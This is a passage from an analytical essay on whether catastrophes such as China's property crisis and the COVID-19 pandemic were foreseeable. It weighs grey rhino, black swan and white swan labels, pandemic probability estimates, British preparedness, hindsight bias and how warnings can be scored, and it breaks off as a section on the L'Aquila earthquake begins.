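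Property was the most serious of the named risks. Developers went on borrowing throughout the campaign against debt, according to Rhodium Group, and the bubble kept growing. In August 2020 regulators introduced the "three red lines", which limited a developer's debts relative to its assets and its equity and required it to hold enough cash to cover its short-term debts. The more of these limits a developer met, the more it could borrow. A few months later the country's chief banking regulator, Guo Shuqing, called property the biggest grey rhino among China's financial risks and said that property-linked loans made up 39 per cent of all bank lending, as reported in Caixin's *Real Estate Is Biggest 'Gray Rhino' Threat to China's Financial System* (2020). Evergrande, one of the largest developers, had breached all three lines, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 6/2021* (2021). Its crisis became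 public in September 2021, and the bubble burst.

China's property crisis is the closest thing to a test of Wucker's ideas. It supports her claim that the largest dangers are often visible, because Chinese officials had publicly named the property bubble four years before it burst. It gives less support to her remedy. The three red lines were much like the automatic rules she recommends, and Liu argues in *China's Real Estate Problem* that they triggered the developers' crisis. A developer that needs new loans to repay old ones fails when it can no longer get them. Unlike reinforcing a bridge, deflating a bubble can itself cause much of the loss.

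Wucker argues in defence that the government was slowing the bubble's growth to prevent a much bigger crisis later. That may be true, but nobody can observe the bigger crisis to compare it with the actual one. The actual crisis has been long. Property sales and investment were falling again after May 2025, according to Caixin's *Nine Takeaways as Politburo Charts a Cautious and Flexible Economic Course* (2025).

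### The five rhinos of June 2016

Wucker has also named grey rhinos in advance. In her Carnegie Council talk in June 2016, she listed the top five for global policy. She chose them by comparing annual risk lists from organizations such as the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Eurasia Group, looking at which threats appeared most often and how high they ranked.

| Threat named in 2016 | What Wucker pointed to | What has happened since |
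|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation of the European Union | The British referendum, refugees, economic imbalances | Britain voted to leave that month and left in 2020. No other member has left, and Greece kept the euro. |
| Liquidity shocks in financial markets | Low interest rates, bubbles, oil prices, Chinese debt | Central banks had to rescue bond markets in March 2020, and again in Britain in 2022. There has been no repeat of 2008. |
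| US political instability | Divided parties, hatred in public debate, paralysis | A crowd stormed the Capitol in January 2021 to overturn an election. The government shut down for 43 days in 2025. |
| Climate change | Action after the Paris agreement, but too little | Carbon dioxide levels kept rising. 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than the pre-industrial average. |
| The Middle East | Several unstable states, oil prices, youth unemployment, refugees | Hamas attacked Israel in 2023 and war followed in Gaza. The Syrian government fell in 2024, and Israel and Iran attacked each other directly. |

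All five threats on Wucker's list materialised in a loose sense, but she stated none of them precisely enough to be judged right or wrong. "Fragmentation" could have meant that at least one country would leave the European Union by the end of 2020, which happened, or that the euro would lose a member, which has not happened. A liquidity shock could have meant an emergency in a major bond market or another failure on the scale of Lehman Brothers. When an audience member asked what would set off the next financial crisis, Wucker said she had no idea what particular thing it would be.

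All five were also under way when she spoke. Syria was at war, the planet was warming, and the British referendum was days off. A forecast that existing troubles will continue is often right but takes little foresight. The list's most obvious omission is a pandemic, even though Wucker had written in her book that a much bigger threat to global health was "not a matter of if but when".

More recent lists show that some of these worries have lasted. *These are the top 10 risks in 2026* (Elsner, 2026) reports that environmental risks dominate the World Economic Forum's long-term ranking, although economic conflict between states ranks first for 2026. Eurasia Group's *The Top 10 Global Risks for 2026* (Bremmer, 2026) attributes the year's uncertainty to the United States unwinding its own global order. President Trump's effort to remove checks on his power tops the group's list, according to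 NDTV's *From Trump And AI To Russia And Water*. The Stimson Center's *Top 10 Global Risks* also points to the United States, citing the militarisation of its cities. These rankings record what experts worry about, and Wucker compiled her list from earlier editions of such rankings, so they can't independently confirm it.

Wucker's method also seems to pick out threats that aren't neglected, since a threat that tops many published risk lists is getting plenty of attention. She answers that grey rhinos are threats people talk about but don't act on. Applying that test would require measuring action as well as attention, and deciding how much action is enough. On climate change, she told her audience that momentum was growing but that nobody she had talked to thought it was sufficient.

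### Objections and Wucker's answers

"Highly probable" is the part of Wucker's definition that most needs a number, and she doesn't give one. When a member of her 2016 audience asked about natural disasters, she recalled an article that put the chance of a large earthquake in the Pacific Northwest at about one in ten over the next 50 years, and said she had struggled over whether to count it. She decided that such disasters were still grey rhinos, though "the timing is a little murky". By that standard, almost any recurring disaster is highly probable. If the risk is the same every year, odds of one in ten over 50 years are about 0.2 per cent a year, and it takes nearly 330 years for the chance to pass one half.

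Wucker acknowledges the problem of timing. Her book describes Michael Burry, a fund manager who began betting against subprime mortgages in 2005. His investors complained that he wasn't making money fast enough, and he had to dismiss half his staff before the bet paid off. She also mentions investors who bet that Japan's growing debt would bring down the price of its bonds, and who had been losing money for two decades when she wrote. Both bets were based on a visible danger, and her definition gives no way to tell in advance which would pay off.

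Without numbers it is also hard to decide which threat deserves money first. In *Swans, Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates* (Kutler, 2021), Nick Sanna, who heads an institute for risk analysis, says the grey rhino can help organisations identify risks but becomes "a nice conceptual exercise" without formal assessment behind it. Wucker would probably not object, since she told Jaye that she offers a way to frame the right questions and that anyone looking for a clear plan will not find one.

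A more damaging objection is that most of her cases are disasters. Researchers who begin with a disaster and look back for warnings will nearly always find some, because in any large organisation somebody is usually worried about something. But they can't learn this way how often equally loud warnings were followed by no disaster.

Wucker once made this mistake herself, in a Harvard classroom exercise based on the Challenger disaster. Her group had to decide whether to enter a car race on a cold morning, knowing that an engine gasket sometimes failed in the cold. The students had data only from races in which the gasket had failed, and these showed no clear pattern. They never asked for data on the successful races, all of which had taken place in warmer weather. Wucker concludes that people should study averted dangers as well as disasters, and she regrets that averted dangers don't make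 headlines. The same reasoning applies to her book, because the few successes it includes were chosen and can't replace a full set of warnings, including those that proved false. Participants at one of her workshops called false alarms "limping hippos", and she agreed that such alarms were a big problem.

As Taleb's story of the cockpit doors showed, successful prevention can look like a false alarm. This makes Wucker's theory difficult to refute, because its supporters can blame neglect when a disaster happens and credit timely action when one doesn't. Wucker comes close to doing this with Typhoon Haiyan. Before the storm struck the Philippines in November 2013, the government broadcast frequent warnings and put aircraft, helicopters and ships on standby, but thousands of people died. Wucker concedes that sometimes no amount of preparation is enough, but in the next paragraph she counts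 Haiyan among the storms in which people died because leaders were overconfident or complacent.

She has since offered a version of the idea that would be easier to test. She told Goldkorn that a grey rhino is something that only some people neglect, and that those who don't neglect it have a large advantage. Researchers could compare people who faced the same threat at the same time and see whether those who prepared fared better. But this definition is also looser, because somebody neglects almost every danger.

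### Predictable surprises

Other writers described neglected dangers before Wucker, or have given them different names. One such name is the "black elephant", a cross between a black swan and the elephant in the room. Michael Mainelli of the London firm Z/Yen described it to Kutler as a looming disaster that everyone can see but nobody wants to acknowledge.

The fullest earlier account is *Predictable Surprises* (2004) by Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, two specialists in negotiation and decision-making. Bazerman also taught the class in which Wucker met the racing problem. A predictable surprise, in their sense, catches people unprepared even though they already had all the information they needed to anticipate it. They list six features:

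- Leaders know that the problem exists and will not solve itself.
- People in the organisation can see it getting worse.
- Fixing it costs a lot now, while the benefits come later.
- The cost of fixing it is certain, while the loss it would prevent is uncertain, though probably much larger.
- People prefer to leave things as they are.
- A small, vocal group profits from inaction and works to prevent change.

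Several of these match obstacles that Wucker describes, and both books discuss Enron. The main difference is that Bazerman and Watkins say what to look for. An investigator can use memos and minutes written before an event, rather than people's later memories, to check whether leaders knew about a problem and whether staff saw it growing. Public records alone would be enough to show that the Chinese property bubble meets most of the criteria.

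By these criteria, Bazerman and Watkins also count the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a predictable surprise, because officials had known for years that airline security was weak, and airlines had resisted paying to improve it. Taleb calls the attacks a black swan for the victims, not for the officials, so the two verdicts need not conflict.

Their list of six features leaves out how likely a disaster is. A company may know its factory is unsafe, watch it deteriorate, refuse to pay for repairs, and still close the factory years later without an accident.

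## Was COVID-19 a white swan?

We have an unusually full record of what people expected before COVID-19. Governments had ranked the risk of a pandemic, officials had rehearsed one, and past epidemics give a rough idea of how often such events occur. By the time Taleb called COVID-19 a white swan in March 2020, he had also given two warnings himself.

### Taleb's warnings

The first is a passage in *The Black Swan* where Taleb argues that travel makes epidemics worse, because a few germs come to dominate and "the successful killer will spread vastly more effectively". He also mentions the risk of "a very strange acute virus spreading throughout the planet". The passage comes from the postscript he wrote for the second edition of 2010, after SARS and the 2009 influenza pandemic had shown how fast a new virus could travel. Mothership and YPO's *dealing with deep uncertainty* (2020), which reports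 a talk Taleb gave to chief executives that April, both wrongly credit it to the 2007 book.

The passage describes a kind of event but gives no date or probability. According to Mothership, Taleb called it a description, not a prediction. He still considered the danger serious in 2017, when North Korea was threatening to fire missiles at Guam. He told Bloomberg then that pandemics and terrorism were greater risks to the United States (NYU's *'Black Swan' Writer Taleb Downplays North Korean Nuclear Threat*).

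The second warning was about the actual outbreak. On 26 January 2020, Taleb published a short note with Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam, who study complex systems. By then the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted about 2,000 confirmed cases, 29 of them outside China, and 56 deaths. China had acknowledged six days earlier that the virus passed between people, and had since closed off Wuhan. A group at Imperial College London had just estimated that each infected person was infecting 2.6 others on average, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.5. The WHO's emergency committee had met that week, but the WHO did not declare an international emergency until 30 January.

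Many officials were calmer. On 16 January Sweden's Public Health Agency judged the risk of the disease spreading to Sweden to be very low. In an interview quoted in *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work*, a senior officer at the agency explained that new viruses appear in China every year, sometimes several times a year, so the first reports did not seem especially worrying. This base-rate argument was reasonable, since nearly all such reports come to nothing. The economist Nouriel Roubini recalled that hardly anyone outside China was paying attention to COVID-19 when the year began (Roubini (2020), in *Revisiting the White Swans of 2020*).

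Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, in *Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens*, argued that the early figures were probably too low. Estimates of how fast the virus would spread were based on past outbreaks, when people travelled less. Estimates of how many people each case infects are averages, and a small sample tends to miss the rare "superspreaders" who infect dozens. Death counts lag behind case counts. They added that nobody knew whether people without symptoms could pass on the virus, and that if they could, checking temperatures at ports might not work. They expected mass infection to overwhelm contact tracing and urged governments to restrict movement early, before knowing the virus's true properties.

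Much of this held up. Superspreaders mattered, people infected others before showing symptoms, and most countries' contact tracers could not keep up. The note was less accurate about the fatality rate. The lag before deaths did bias estimates downwards, but health services missed most mild infections, which biased them upwards by more. The note also asserts that growing travel has brought the world close to conditions in which human extinction becomes certain. COVID-19 does not support this claim, since it killed well under 1 per cent of humanity.

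The note was an early and clear warning to act. It is weaker evidence that anyone could have foreseen this particular pandemic, because the virus was already in several countries, and Norman and colleagues did not estimate how likely it was to spread further. Nearly everything they wrote would also have applied to SARS in 2003, which ended after about 8,000 known infections.

In the Bloomberg interview two months later, Taleb summarised the warning as "you should kill it in the egg". According to The New Yorker's *The Pandemic Isn’t a Black Swan*, he complained that governments "did not want to spend pennies in January" and would now have to spend trillions. Taleb was making two claims, that a pandemic was sure to come and that governments could have stopped this one cheaply. The second is much harder to establish. Isolating people with symptoms had ended SARS because they were most infectious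 in their second week of illness, but people with COVID-19 were most infectious before or soon after symptoms appeared.

Taleb's first claim follows the same reasoning he had already applied to the financial crisis of 2008. On a web page headed *The Black Swan*, he calls that crisis unavoidable and therefore not a black swan, "just as a drunk and incompetent pilot would eventually crash ...". Someone who knows about the pilot can be sure that he will crash without knowing on which flight.

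Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) later applied this distinction to the pandemic in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*. They write that the central misunderstanding of *The Black Swan* is to overlook events that have "stable and well-known properties" but still can't be predicted. For example, a hurricane heading for Florida may be unlike any before it, but people still board up their windows. Calling the pandemic a white swan therefore doesn't imply that anyone could have forecast the death toll.

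### Who else expected a pandemic?

Many people with no stake in Taleb's theory also expected a pandemic, so the case for calling COVID-19 a white swan doesn't depend on him. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in a March 2015 talk that if anything killed more than 10 million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be an infectious virus rather than a war (*Investigating an Emerging Virus During a Sudden Pandemic Outbreak*). In 2008, the environmental scientist Vaclav Smil wrote that people "remain highly vulnerable to another episode of viral pandemic", in a chapter that The MIT Press Reader later published as *A Complete History of Pandemics*.

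Governments had put similar views in writing. In the 2017 National Risk Register, the British government's public list of possible emergencies, officials gave pandemic influenza the highest impact rating and estimated that it could infect half the population and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. In January 2019 the US director of national intelligence told Congress that the country and the world would remain vulnerable to the next influenza pandemic or another large outbreak of contagious disease.

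The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel of experts convened by the WHO and the World Bank, came closest to describing what followed. In September 2019 it warned of "a very real threat" of a fast-moving pandemic, caused by a respiratory pathogen, that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy.

Officials also rehearsed pandemics that year. Between January and August 2019 the US health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which travellers brought a new influenza virus home from China, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. On 18 October the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held Event 201 in New York with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. In its scenario, a fictional coronavirus spread from bats to pigs to people in Brazil and killed 65 million people in 18 months. After the real outbreak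 began, the centre explained that the exercise had not been a prediction.

Specialists in public health expected a pandemic, but people who monitor risks in general were often more worried about other things. Although the World Economic Forum had helped to run Event 201, the experts it surveyed for its January 2020 risk report ranked infectious disease tenth by impact and left it out of their ten most likely risks.

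Even specialists expected a pandemic only in general terms. *On the Emergence of Cryptococcus gattii in the Pacific Northwest*, an October 2019 paper on a fungal disease, describes how the mixing of influenza strains will "predictably" produce new and possibly pandemic viruses, but in "unpredictable black swan ways". In its account of the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, travel and weak health services made a large outbreak seem inevitable in hindsight, but nobody could have predicted that it would start with sick bats in a hollow tree where children played.

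### How often do such pandemics happen?

Warnings alone can't show that a pandemic was likely, since experts warn of many things that never happen. The historical frequency of pandemics is better evidence, and two studies have measured different parts of it.

In a paper published in May 2020, the statistician Pasquale Cirillo and Taleb studied the death tolls of 72 epidemics and pandemics that had each killed at least 1,000 people, beginning with the plague of Athens in 429 BC. They adjusted the tolls for the growth of the world's population and, since many of the old ones are little better than guesses, repeated the analysis with low and high estimates. They found that the distribution of tolls has a tail so fat that its exponent is below 1, which means that the average toll of past epidemics is almost useless for predicting the toll of the next one. The expected toll is infinite in theory,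 though the number of people alive sets a very high limit on it.

Taleb and colleagues explain this by how infections multiply. If each infected person infects 1.5 others, one case leads to about 58 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If each infects 2.5 others, it leads to more than 9,500. A modest difference in how a virus spreads, or in how people behave, can therefore change the death toll enormously. They show that if growth rates follow a common thin-tailed distribution, the exponential, the number of victims follows a power law.

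Cirillo and Taleb's result describes how bad a pandemic may be, but not how likely one is in a given year. Marco Marani, a hydrologist who had worked on flood statistics, and three colleagues estimated that probability in 2021. They compiled a worldwide record of epidemics since 1600 and measured each one's intensity as the number of deaths divided by the epidemic's duration and by the world population at the time. They then fitted a probability distribution to the intensities and combined it with the number of epidemics that began each year. Like Cirillo and Taleb, they found a power-law tail. Its exponent was 0.71, which means that about one in five epidemics above a given high level of intensity will be at least ten times as intense as that level.

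Marani and colleagues put the chance of a pandemic with an impact similar to COVID-19's at about 2 per cent in any year. They also estimated that the yearly chance of extreme epidemics could as much as triple in the coming decades, as more diseases pass from animals to people.

If the yearly chance is 2 per cent and one year's outcome doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one such pandemic in 25 years is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other periods and rates.

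| Chance per year | Within 5 years | Within 25 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 5 per cent | 22 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 2 per cent (Marani and colleagues) | 10 per cent | 40 per cent | 87 per cent |
| 6 per cent (their upper figure for coming decades) | 27 per cent | 79 per cent | Nearly 100 per cent |

Both studies came out after the pandemic had started, but anyone could have made a cruder estimate in 2019. Three influenza pandemics in the century before COVID-19 (1918, 1957 and 1968) each killed roughly a million people or more, which suggests a rate of about 3 per cent a year for pandemics of at least that size. Only the 1918 pandemic killed a larger share of humanity than COVID-19 did, which suggests about 1 per cent a year for pandemics on that scale. Marani and colleagues' figure falls between these two estimates.

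These rates are inexact, and conditions have changed since the years they describe. Taleb and colleagues argue that the historical gaps between pandemics understate today's risk, because global travel has grown so much. But medical advances reduce the risk. For example, antibiotics now cure plague, which caused some of the worst epidemics in the record. The yearly chance could plausibly be half or twice the central estimate.

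Taleb's word "sure" is therefore right over a century or two, but over the five years that a government might plan for, the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 was only about one in ten. The figures don't support the view that it was a freak event either.

### Planning for the wrong pandemic

The British government had foreseen a pandemic and planned for one, but it was still badly unprepared. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's July 2024 report on preparedness found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

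Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Its planners assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so they concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the deaths. That assumption is reasonable for influenza, because people usually pass it on within two or three days of catching it, which leaves contact tracers little time to find and isolate the next people infected. COVID-19 at first took about twice as long to pass from one person to the next, so a country with enough tests and tracers could slow it. Britain had few of either in early 2020. Its large stockpile of antiviral drugs was for influenza and did not work against a coronavirus.

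Officials had considered new diseases other than influenza, but as a much smaller danger than pandemic influenza. The 2017 register has a separate entry for "emerging infectious diseases", with a scenario in which several thousand people fall ill and up to 100 die. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. The register covered a catastrophic pandemic and a new non-influenza virus, but no entry combined the two.

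In February 2016 British health officials held an exercise called Alice, which rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus that had first appeared in people in 2012. That October a much larger exercise called Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic, and its report concluded that the UK could not cope with a severe one. By June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the report's 22 recommendations, so much of the work would have remained undone even if the planners had chosen the right virus.

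The inquiry concluded that a coronavirus pandemic had been foreseeable and that leaving it out of the risk assessments was a fundamental error. Hindsight may have biased that judgment, but evidence from before 2020 supports it. SARS and MERS had shown that coronaviruses could pass from animals to people and kill many of those infected, and the organisers of Event 201 had thought a coronavirus pandemic plausible enough to hold an exercise about one.

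South Korea had prepared for a coronavirus. In 2015 a single traveller brought MERS there, and 186 people caught it, 38 of whom died. The government then changed its laws on contact tracing and arranged for rapid approval of new tests. Early in 2020 it was testing people on a large scale while Britain was short of tests. South Korean officials hadn't forecast COVID-19 any better than British ones, but their country had recently had an outbreak of a similar virus. What counted as foreseeable therefore depended partly on each country's experience.

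### The case for a black swan

Barth and Schreft accept that pandemics had happened before and that experts had long warned of another. They still call COVID-19 a black swan because it "dramatically altered understanding" of how fast a disease could spread around the world and how much supply chains depended on one another. Economists and businesses changed their models as a result.

They support this verdict with a checklist of five features for classifying events afterwards. The features take different forms after different kinds of event. The table shows the two ends of their scale for large events and what they report about COVID-19.

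| Feature | After a white swan | After a black swan | After COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government intervention | Minimal, with adjustments to existing rules | Large in scale | Stimulus packages and emergency lending |
| News coverage | Brief, perhaps the biggest story of the month | Almost constant for a long period | Live counts of cases and deaths |
| Coordination between agencies and countries | Small changes to existing arrangements | Major agreements and new bodies | Health departments worked with each other and the WHO, with limited success |
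| Adaptation by business | Mostly business as usual | Whole industries reorganise | Working from home, and new partnerships to develop vaccines |
| Legislation | Interest but no new laws | New and far-reaching laws | The CARES Act, a US relief law, passed within days of the fall in economic activity |

In Barth and Schreft's list, no single feature is necessary or sufficient, and an event belongs to whichever category it fits best. They call the conditions' vagueness "a feature, not a bug", because they want users to compare events with one another instead of measuring them against a fixed standard.

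All five features describe what people did after the event rather than what they knew before it. Suppose astronomers announced that a large asteroid would hit the Earth in ten years. Governments would spend heavily, newspapers would write about little else, countries would set up joint bodies, businesses would move away from the impact zone, and parliaments would pass emergency laws. The asteroid would count as a black swan on all five features, even though everyone had known the date for a decade.

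They also classify some of their own examples by size. They write that SARS looked like a black swan when it appeared but that "its small scale makes it a grey swan", and they call the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center a grey swan because it did limited harm. But the number of people an event kills has no bearing on whether anyone had imagined it.

The response to an event can still be indirect evidence of surprise. A government that had expected to close much of the economy would probably have had a relief scheme ready instead of writing one in a few weeks. But the lack of a scheme shows only that the government was unprepared. That could be because nobody imagined the event or because people imagined it and neglected it, so the checklist doesn't distinguish a black swan from a grey rhino.

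Barth and Schreft sometimes set the checklist aside. They say the reaction to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident was strong enough for a black swan, but they class the accident as grey because people learned relatively little from it. They call the March 2020 stress in the US Treasury market a white swan because such markets had been under stress before, even though the Federal Reserve bought government bonds on a large scale to calm the market. In both cases, they give prior knowledge more weight than the size of the response. If they had treated COVID-19 the same way, the long history of pandemics would have counted against calling it a black swan.

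Barth and Schreft's remaining claim is that the pandemic changed how people understood the world. This claim is weak when applied to the speed of transmission. They point out that international tourist arrivals rose from 698 million in 2002 to almost 1.5 billion in 2019, which helps to explain why COVID-19 spread so much further than SARS. But these statistics were public. In January 2020, Norman and colleagues concluded from the growth of travel that diseases would spread faster, and Taleb had reached the same conclusion ten years earlier.

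They have a better case on the economy. Many companies discovered only in 2020 which distant suppliers they depended on, and few people who had worried about a pandemic had thought in detail about what it would do to ordinary businesses.

### The disease and the shutdown

In *Black Swan Events*, written early in the first lockdowns, the technology writer Alex Danco (2020) distinguished the disease from its economic effects. He wrote that "We were warned" about the disease, so he did not consider it a black swan. But he thought the wave of business failures and unemployment might be one. He said people who imagined a pandemic had thought of the immediate medical consequences, or of films in which nearly everyone is dead. As far as he could tell, nobody had asked what would happen if people couldn't leave home for three months and every small business closed at once.

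The record partly supports him. In its 2019 guidance on influenza pandemics, the WHO advised against ever closing borders or quarantining people exposed to the virus. The British inquiry found that ministers and officials had given little thought to lockdowns before 2020. But closures were not new. Many American cities shut schools, churches and theatres in 1918, and Mexico closed non-essential businesses for five days during the influenza outbreak of 2009. Nobody seems to have planned for closures lasting months in most of the world at the same time.

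Government closure orders caused only part of the economic damage. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone data to compare American businesses on either side of boundaries between places with different rules. Customer visits fell by about 60 per cent overall, but legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that because most people were already staying away by choice. Economists had seen customers do the same during SARS, so at least this part of the shock had a precedent.

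In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board expected a pandemic that killed 50 to 80 million people to cost nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. The WHO estimates that COVID-19 caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020, when economists had expected it to grow by about 3 per cent, a shortfall of around 6 per cent. The board was roughly right about the size of the economic loss, but it had expected that loss from a much deadlier disease. It had not foreseen how much income people and governments would give up to keep the death toll down.

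### Grey swans and the missing probability

Some writers prefer to call COVID-19 a grey swan. The label is hard to defend if it means an unprecedented and highly unlikely event, but it fits much better in Barth and Schreft's sense, where only the event's probability is unknown.

Before the outbreak, the economists John Kay and Mervyn King took a similar position in their book *Radical Uncertainty*. They wrote that "we must expect to be hit by an epidemic" caused by a virus that does not yet exist. Kay posted the passage on 15 March 2020, noting that they had finished the manuscript well before anyone had heard of the new coronavirus. He said the pandemic was neither a black swan nor a low-probability event.

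Kay and King also think it misleading to give such an event a probability at all. Past frequencies are a good guide only if the process behind them stays the same. They argue that the harm a pandemic does depends at least as much on medical knowledge, which keeps changing, as on the germ. They would presumably reject the 2 per cent figure for this reason and describe possible pandemics in stories instead.

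Their objection is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but a rough one can still be useful. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 within 25 years is more than one in five, and at 2 per cent it is about two in five. A health minister can decide whether to keep a stock of masks without knowing which figure is correct, but an insurer needs to know in order to set a price. The same pandemic may therefore be close to a white swan for the minister and a grey swan for the insurer.

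### Which verdict is right?

Most of the disagreement disappears once each writer says what exactly was or wasn't foreseen.

| Description of the event | What people knew before 2020 | Label that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Another pandemic, at some time | Public health experts were sure of it | White swan |
| A pandemic as damaging as COVID-19, within 25 years | Possible, with a chance of very roughly 20 to 50 per cent | Grey swan in Barth and Schreft's sense |
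| A pandemic caused by a coronavirus | SARS and MERS had made it plausible, but British planners left it out | Grey swan |
| This virus, spreading from Wuhan at the end of 2019 | Nobody knew | None |
| Months of closures across most of the world | Short, local closures had happened, but almost nobody had planned for this | Black swan for most observers |

The fourth row has no label because nobody can foresee any natural disaster in that much detail. If failing to predict the exact virus, place and year made a pandemic a black swan, every pandemic and earthquake would be one. Strong Towns' *Not a Black Swan* compares pandemics to roulette, in which nobody can predict which spin will lose but anyone who plays long enough will lose.

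Taleb is right about the first row, and his January note treats outbreaks in general as inevitable. Barth and Schreft, as economists concerned with financial stability, are mostly thinking of the last row, but they are wrong to apply that verdict to the pandemic as a whole. Taleb's slogan is just as misleading if it suggests that all the consequences were foreseeable. His own statistics imply that the death toll was not. The distribution of pandemic deaths he and Cirillo found has such a fat tail that someone who was certain in 2019 that a pandemic was coming would still not have known whether to expect one million deaths or a hundred million.

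## How can one tell whether a catastrophe was foreseeable?

The case for calling COVID-19 a white swan rests on documents written before 2020. These are better evidence than what officials and experts now say they expected, because once people know how something turned out, they can't reliably reconstruct what they thought before.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this with experiments in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The students estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the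 war had ended, with a different ending for each group, so three of the four endings were false.

Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

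The endings also changed which facts seemed important. One fact in the description was that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. In one class, those who thought the British had won rated this the most important fact, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it much lower. People who search the files after a disaster face the same difficulty. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

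Asking people to ignore the ending hardly helped. When Fischhoff told students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, the average shift was still 9.2 points. When he asked them to guess the answers of other students who had not read an ending, the shift was 8.7 points. Anyone who blames an official for missing a danger has to make a similar guess about what someone who didn't know the outcome would have thought.

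Some change of mind after an event is reasonable. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. After two red draws and two blue ones, the chance that the next ball is blue is one half. If it is blue, Laplace's rule of succession raises the chance of blue on the following draw to 4/7, or about 57 per cent. It would be a mistake to think one would have said 57 per cent before seeing the fifth ball. People make this mistake about their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. The participants remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the things they believed had happened.

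Later studies mostly support the effect. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.6 standard deviations. A 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies found a smaller average of about 0.4. But a database of replications lists two failures, from 2024 and 2025, under Fischhoff (1975), *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. The bias is probably real, but less consistent than 24 results out of 24 would suggest.

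Hindsight can also make an outcome seem less foreseeable. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated the outcome as less foreseeable than they had beforehand, even though they remembered their expectations as closer to it than they had been. An official could therefore remember a forecast as more accurate than it was and still sincerely say that nobody could have known.

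### Five questions about a warning

Documents avoid the problem of memory only if they were written and dated before the event. Even published warnings can be misdated, as Taleb's passage on epidemics was. A secret forecast can count as evidence if the forecaster seals it, as Sornette's group did with its bubble forecasts, and later opens every sealed forecast, including the wrong ones.

It also matters how closely the warning matched the event, including in size. *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) points out that a war can have 200 casualties or a million. Even naming the right kind of event is uncommon. *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts* (Mouynes, 2026) graded 135 year-ahead outlooks and found that 16 per cent named the event that later moved markets. A match is weaker evidence of foresight if the outlook also named dozens of other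 dangers.

A warning should come with a probability and a deadline, because without a deadline it can never turn out wrong. But people overestimate the chance that something will happen before a deadline, because they expect it too soon. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) examined forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict events. Among events that forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance, those with a fixed date happened 23.2 per cent of the time, while those that could happen at any time before a deadline happened only 17.1 per cent of the time.

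*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) shows that accurate forecasts can look too low when they are checked before their deadline. Its example is a 2008 study that gave an area of California less than a 10 per cent chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 within 30 years. In 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck Ridgecrest, in that area. Suppose that seismologists had correctly given each of 100 faults a 10 per cent chance. After 11 years, about four would have produced a large earthquake, but nobody could count the other 96 as quiet until 2038. Anyone who scored only the settled forecasts would find an earthquake in every case, even though the 10 per cent estimate was correct.

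Other warnings were equally confident but came to nothing. They are hard to count because few people record them. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) gives rough false-alarm rates for "superforecasters", the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. To catch 50 per cent of the events that happen, superforecasters would have to raise a false alarm on 16 per cent of the questions where the event does not happen. To catch 84 per cent, they would have to raise one on half of those questions.

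Those figures are for questions on which the event was reasonably likely. Suppose the same skill applied to a disaster with a 1 per cent chance each year. Over 1,000 years, a superforecaster who caught half of the roughly ten disasters would raise about 158 false alarms, more than 30 for each correct one. So one correct warning about a rare disaster doesn't show that people should have believed it at the time. They may still have been wise to act on it. About 3 per cent of the alarms would be correct, so preparing would be worthwhile whenever it cost less than 3 per cent of the loss it prevented. Some of the alarms counted as false might also have been correct warnings of disasters that preparation averted.

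A warning makes an event foreseeable only for people who had access to it. An agency that kept a warning in a classified file could have foreseen the disaster, but the public could not.

### The L'Aquila earthquake

In early 2009, small tremors kept shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila. Six scientists and a government official met there on 31 March to assess the danger. Six days later a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed about 300 people. In October 2012 a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison for manslaughter.

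Two earlier warnings came from Italy's official earthquake hazard map, published in 2004, and from Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who believed he could predict earthquakes from radon gas.

| Question | Hazard map | Giuliani |
|---|---|---|
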